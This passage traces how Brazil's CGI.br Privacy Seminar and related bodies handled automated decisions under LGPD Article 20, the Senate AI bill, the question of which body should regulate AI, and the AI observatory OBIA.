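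On balance, the case for a human reviewer is stronger when the stakes are high and the data leave out something important. But it depends on the reviewer having enough information and the authority to overturn the result, and the 2018 wording guaranteed neither.

### Did the panels influence the text?

The idea of reviewing automated decisions predates the 2016 panels, which took place two years before the LGPD and the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The European Union's 1995 directive already restricted decisions based solely on automated processing. Brazil's own law on credit records, Law 12.414 of 2011, let consumers ask for a review of decisions made exclusively by automated means and learn the main criteria of a risk analysis, subject to business secrecy. Article 20 of the LGPD has much the same structure.

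The data protection bill was also in Congress by the time the panels met in late August 2016. In July, Bioni (2016) discussed profiling and automated decisions under the bill's Article 13 in *Seminário Conjunto*, a set of slides for a seminar on the bill at the lower house. Bioni was concerned that a company could feed anonymous data into an automated system and still draw conclusions about people as members of a group. For example, a lender could mark down everyone in a neighbourhood without knowing their names.

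The panels helped to explain a right that already existed in Brazilian credit law, and the drafters could have taken it from that law or from Europe. The idea of a human reviewer more likely came from the European regulation, which took effect in May 2018, since Monteiro's summary of the 2016 panels doesn't mention one. Speaking of the LGPD in general, Gatto said she could not draw a direct connection between the Seminar and the bill's progress, though she thought some impact was inevitable. No one has matched a speech from these sessions to a phrase in Article 20.

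### The ANPD's work on automated decisions

Much now depends on how the ANPD interprets Article 20. In November 2024 it called for input on AI and the review of automated decisions. It accepted submissions until January 2025 and summarised them in a technical note later that year. Its regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026 includes work on AI that covers Article 20.

In 2025 the regulator, the ANPD, also invited companies to apply for a pilot "sandbox" in which they test AI systems under its supervision. The pilot focuses on algorithmic transparency, an issue the 2016 panel had been unable to resolve. The ANPD's enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027 include AI and emerging technologies.

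A regulation could settle several questions that the article leaves open, such as how much of a model's logic a lender must explain before it may claim secrecy, and what counts as a genuine review. It could also address decisions that a company might claim are not "solely" automated even though an employee merely approves what the software recommends. It is less certain whether the ANPD could make human review compulsory, because Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph requiring it to regulate the matter. The Seminar returned to human intervention in a 2022 panel.

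## Sessions on artificial intelligence and the AI bill, 2022 to 2026

Artificial intelligence was one of the Seminar's three themes in August 2022. José Gontijo, then CGI.br's coordinator, cited AI's challenges to privacy in NIC.br's announcement as an example of the current subjects the Seminar would cover. That year, a Senate commission began drafting a general law on AI, and several of the Seminar's regular participants worked on it.

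### The 2022 sessions

The AI sessions filled the first morning, according to Cetic.br's *13th Privacy Seminar* (2022). Marielza Oliveira, a director at UNESCO, gave the opening keynote on principles and ethics in the use of personal data in AI systems, which Danilo Doneda moderated. A panel on the "right to human intervention in automated decisions" followed. Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, then commented on the morning's discussions. Almeida also held a chair at the University of São Paulo that exists under an agreement with NIC.br.

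The panel's title named a right that the LGPD no longer contained, since human review had dropped out of Article 20 before the law took effect. Each sector had one speaker:

- Ana Carolina Lima of AqualtuneLab, for civil society
- Edson Prestes of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul, for academia
- Lucas Borges de Carvalho of the ANPD, for government
- Renato Leite Monteiro of Twitter, for business

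Monteiro had argued for a right to explanation at the 2019 edition, before joining the company. Miriam Wimmer moderated.

This panel was balanced by the Seminar's usual standard, but it included nobody from a bank or a credit bureau. Credit had been one of President Bolsonaro's reasons for vetoing human review, and a lender could have told the audience how many refusals customers contest and what it costs to have an employee look at each one.

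On the second day, Cetic.br presented a new survey on privacy, covering individuals, companies and public organisations. The announced results included how worried Internet users were about giving personal data online, how many companies had a data protection officer, and whether public bodies offered an online channel for complaints about personal data. Most of these measure how far organisations had put the LGPD into practice, and the announcement mentioned no results on AI.

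### The jurists' commission

By 2022 Congress had three bills on AI, numbered 5.051 of 2019, 21 of 2020 and 872 of 2021. The commission's task was to help the Senate prepare a single text to replace them (Senado Federal, 2022). Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and Doneda, Wimmer and Bruno Bioni were among its members.

A few months before the Seminar, the commission discussed many of the same topics. Senado Federal's *Audiências Públicas* lists Almeida as a speaker on a 28 April panel about what an AI law should regulate. Tanara Lauschner, who later joined the Seminar's programme committee, spoke on the same panel. On 12 May Doneda moderated a hearing on bias and discrimination. The commission also held an international seminar, with one panel on data protection and the regulation of AI.

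The audience in São Paulo that August could therefore question people who were drafting the law while the text could still change. But the session titles all presented AI as a problem of personal data, and none mentioned the commission or a law on AI.

The commission reported in December 2022, and the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced its text as Bill 2338 in May 2023. The bill sorts AI systems by risk and gives rights to the people they affect, including a right to human review of some decisions. It could therefore bring back part of what Article 20 lost.

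### Public security and open finance in 2023

The 2023 edition covered AI on its third day, under "global privacy and emerging technologies", rather than as a separate theme. The keynote speakers NIC.br announced included Ivana Bartoletti, global privacy director at the technology services company Wipro and a co-founder of the Women Leading in AI Network. CGI.br's outline of the day includes panels on risk and impact assessments, on the regulation of digital platforms, and on the LGPD and the use of AI in public security. The outline does not mention the AI bill, which the Senate had received three months earlier.

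The LGPD exempts data that the authorities process only for public security or criminal investigation from most of its rules, and leaves such data to a separate law. Speakers had discussed a draft of that law at the 2020 edition, but Congress had not passed one when the 2023 panel met. Article 20 lets people ask for a review when a bank's software rejects their loan application, but not when a police camera wrongly matches them with a wanted suspect, although that mistake may lead to an arrest.

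Maria Luciano attended that year for Connected by Data, a British group campaigning for communities to have a say over data. Luciano (2023), in *CGI.br’s and NIC.br’s Privacy and Personal Data Protection Seminar*, describes no session specifically on AI, but reports an argument that applies directly to AI. It came from a panel on open finance, the system that lets customers share their banking data with other firms. Ramon Vilarino, a researcher at Berkeley and the University of São Paulo, pointed out that racial categories can turn out to have economic content even when no one tried to use them. People must then either accept that race indicates something about a person's finances or explain the history that made it look that way.

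This problem is harder than the one in Dennis Hirsch's 2019 example of Amazon's program for assessing CVs, where adding more women's CVs to the training data might have helped. Vilarino's point holds even when the data is accurate and complete. If a lender deletes every mention of race, a model may still treat Black and white applicants differently because income and address reflect past discrimination.

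On another panel, Fernanda Campagnucci of Open Knowledge Brasil complained that local governments had mostly put the LGPD into practice through contract clauses, which made it a checklist. Her proposals included independent audits, public consultations, and the publication of impact assessments and access logs. She had developed them from a study of São Paulo's transport cards, but a city could also apply them to an AI system.

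Luciano praised the organisers for the mix of gender, race and region on the panels, but said they lacked voices from outside the data protection field. As an example, she cited a remark by Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Junior, the ANPD's president, that Brazilians felt safer thanks to the LGPD and the authority's work. She noted that he gave no evidence for it. The criticism seems fair, especially as Cetic.br had presented survey data on people's privacy concerns at the Seminar a year before.

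### CGI.br's own debate on the bill

CGI.br still had no position on the AI bill in mid-2024, when a Senate vote seemed close. Its members held a first discussion on 26 July, and the minutes record their arguments in some detail (CGI.br, 2024).

Speakers disagreed most clearly about who should be liable for harm. Demi Getschko of NIC.br thought responsibility should fall on whoever uses a system, because developers need freedom to research. Henrique Faulhaber, from the business sector, agreed that the law should regulate uses. He argued that regulating the technology itself would be ineffective because so much of it comes from abroad, and that methods for assessing risk could exaggerate dangers that weren't real.

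Rafael Evangelista, from the scientific community, objected that "user" was a misleading word. A company that buys a foreign system and applies it in Brazil is a user, and he thought it should be responsible for the results. But the word could also shift blame to individual end users, as he said digital platforms often do. Renata Mielli, the coordinator, wanted the bill to divide responsibility across a system's whole life cycle.

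Evangelista's distinction addresses much of Getschko's concern, since a law can leave research alone and still hold companies responsible for what they put on the market. The distinction doesn't settle what happens when the fault lies in a foreign model that the Brazilian buyer couldn't inspect. Mielli's approach deals with that case better, though it would be harder to write into a law.

There were also practical obstacles. The bill had attracted 145 amendments. Bia Barbosa, from the third sector, said that its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, had presented a new version in the Senate without formally filing it, so nobody had access to the final text. Ramon Costa, a technical adviser, added that generative AI had entered the discussion late and that each new draft brought new problems.

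Barbosa doubted that members could agree on the details. She suggested that CGI.br comment only where the bill clearly violated its ten principles for the Internet. Mielli preferred to identify points the committee could improve, such as the definition of AI, and to correct misunderstandings. In one debate she had heard the mistaken claim that the bill would ban facial recognition.

On 23 August the committee discussed the subject again. Barbosa reported that the Senate's AI committee had until 15 September to vote, which left CGI.br no time for a significant contribution, according to CGI.br's minutes (2024). Mielli proposed an extra online meeting before the deadline. She also noted that every business member had joined the working group on AI, and asked the sector to reconsider for the sake of balance. The discussion ended without a decision.

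The Seminar was due to open ten days later and its audience was well suited to the subject, but no one in either discussion suggested debating the bill there. In July, Mielli had named two other events that could contribute to the debate: the seminar of the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Observatory (OBIA) and a possible visit by Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher who writes on the ethics of AI. In August, members mentioned the Seminar only in connection with OBIA's launch.

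### Who should regulate AI

The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024. A month earlier, the law firm Covington & Burling (2024) told clients that the draft before the Senate's AI committee would make the ANPD Brazil's new AI regulator. Under the bill, the ANPD would coordinate a national system in which regulators for fields such as banking or health keep their own responsibilities.

The main argument for the ANPD is that many AI systems use personal data, and the agency already enforces the rules on those data, including Article 20. A single coordinator could also stop regulators from interpreting the same law differently. The ANPD started work on AI without waiting for Congress. According to its technical note (ANPD, 2025), the agency approved its regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026, with AI as item 7, the day before the Senate's vote.

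Business associations objected to the ANPD regulating AI first. In February 2025 a forum of more than 100 of them published its priorities, which are on the website of ABES (2025), the software companies' association. The forum asked the ANPD to be cautious and to regulate AI only where a provision of the LGPD can't work without ANPD rules, and only in relation to personal data. It feared that broader rules would overlap with those of sector regulators and Congress.

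The forum was objecting to early rules under the LGPD, and the passage on AI leaves open whether the ANPD should become coordinator later. The forum's concern about overlap is reasonable, because a bank's credit model could fall under both the central bank and the ANPD. But overlap is also a good reason to have a coordinator, as long as the law makes clear whose decision prevails. The ANPD's capacity may be the more serious problem, because in 2025 the agency took on enforcement of a new law protecting children online, and it would have to supervise AI as well.

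CGI.br also couldn't offer Congress a common view on who should regulate AI. Mielli acknowledged that members disagreed, and Faulhaber called the idea of a central body above the sector agencies contentious. Mielli suggested starting from the committee's earlier work on regulating platforms.

After the Senate's vote, the bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, which set up a special committee on it in 2025. That August, two days after the Seminar ended, experts met to discuss which institutions Brazil needs to govern AI and how to coordinate them. Their topic was close to the question that had divided CGI.br. The meeting's programme, *AI Governance Pathways* (2025), by the Brazilian international relations centre CEBRI, lists NIC.br as a partner. Unlike the Seminar, the meeting was closed to the public.

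### The AI observatory and its seminar

OBIA collects information and indicators on how Brazil develops and uses AI. NIC.br coordinates it. OBIA belongs to the fifth part of the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan, which the science ministry drew up. That part covers support for regulation and governance, and it also includes a research network and a network to strengthen Brazil's presence in international debates on AI. Mielli, who held the science ministry's seat on CGI.br, described OBIA as the plan's first concrete result for Brazilian society. Getschko told the same meeting that OBIA had been in development for some time.

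Getschko wanted OBIA to be passive, gathering data, taking no position for or against regulation, and leaving the conclusions to policymakers. Mielli accepted this but hoped OBIA's indicators would help CGI.br form better opinions, and proposed regular meetings between OBIA and CGI.br.

Members wanted the data for practical reasons. Faulhaber cited a survey in which only 18% of Brazilians used AI, a figure he thought too low. Luanna Roncaratti, from the ministry responsible for digital government, wanted to use NIC.br's research to monitor AI in public services, partly because figures from outside the government would be more impartial. That impartiality is limited, since OBIA is part of the plan whose AI initiatives it is supposed to monitor and evaluate.

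OBIA held its first seminar on 4 September 2024, the day after the Seminar ended. The second followed the same arrangement on 28 August 2025, and CGI.br announced the third for 3 September 2026. According to NIC.br's *2o Seminário do Observatório Brasileiro de IA* (2025), the second had two keynotes and four panels, each with four speakers and a moderator:

| Panel | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Work | Software in hiring, evaluation and dismissal; job losses; retraining |
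| Sustainable development | AI for climate and sustainability; its use of energy and other resources; opportunities for Brazil |
| Education | Changes in teaching and learning; ethical and social dilemmas |
| The "agentic web" | How AI agents change the way people search for and read content online, and what this means for publishers |

The format is much like the Seminar's, with ten minutes for each speaker followed by questions from the public. The subjects are broader and extend beyond data protection. They include the electricity that AI consumes and publishers' loss of readers to AI agents, which the LGPD was not meant to address.

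### Which questions stay with the Seminar

In July 2024 CGI.br adopted a list of seven priority subjects, with separate entries for "data governance and privacy" and "artificial intelligence". The Seminar and OBIA's seminar divide their subjects in roughly the same way. The Seminar's AI sessions in 2022 and 2023 covered ethics in the use of personal data, human intervention in automated decisions, and police use of AI, all of which concern what someone may do with information about a person. OBIA's seminar covers AI's wider effects on the economy and society.

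The division between the Seminar's subjects and OBIA's is least clear in the panel on work. A company that uses software to rank job applicants is processing their personal data, and Article 20 applies if no person makes the decision. A rejected applicant's right to a review therefore falls within the Seminar's traditional subject matter, while the hiring software itself was on OBIA's agenda. OBIA's concept note also lists privacy among the social issues for debate, but none of the four panels was about privacy.

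The division has made AI less visible in the way CGI.br presents the Seminar. For the 2022 edition, the organisers advertised AI as a theme. On its page for the 2025 edition, which marked the event's fifteen years, CGI.br promises discussion of "crucial topics" in privacy and data protection, and mentions AI only when it announces OBIA's seminar. It does the same on the 2026 page. Speakers probably still discussed AI, which would be hard to avoid at a privacy conference in those years. The recordings of the 2024 and 2025 editions, which CGI.br links to, are a better guide to what speakers said about AI than the event's publicity.
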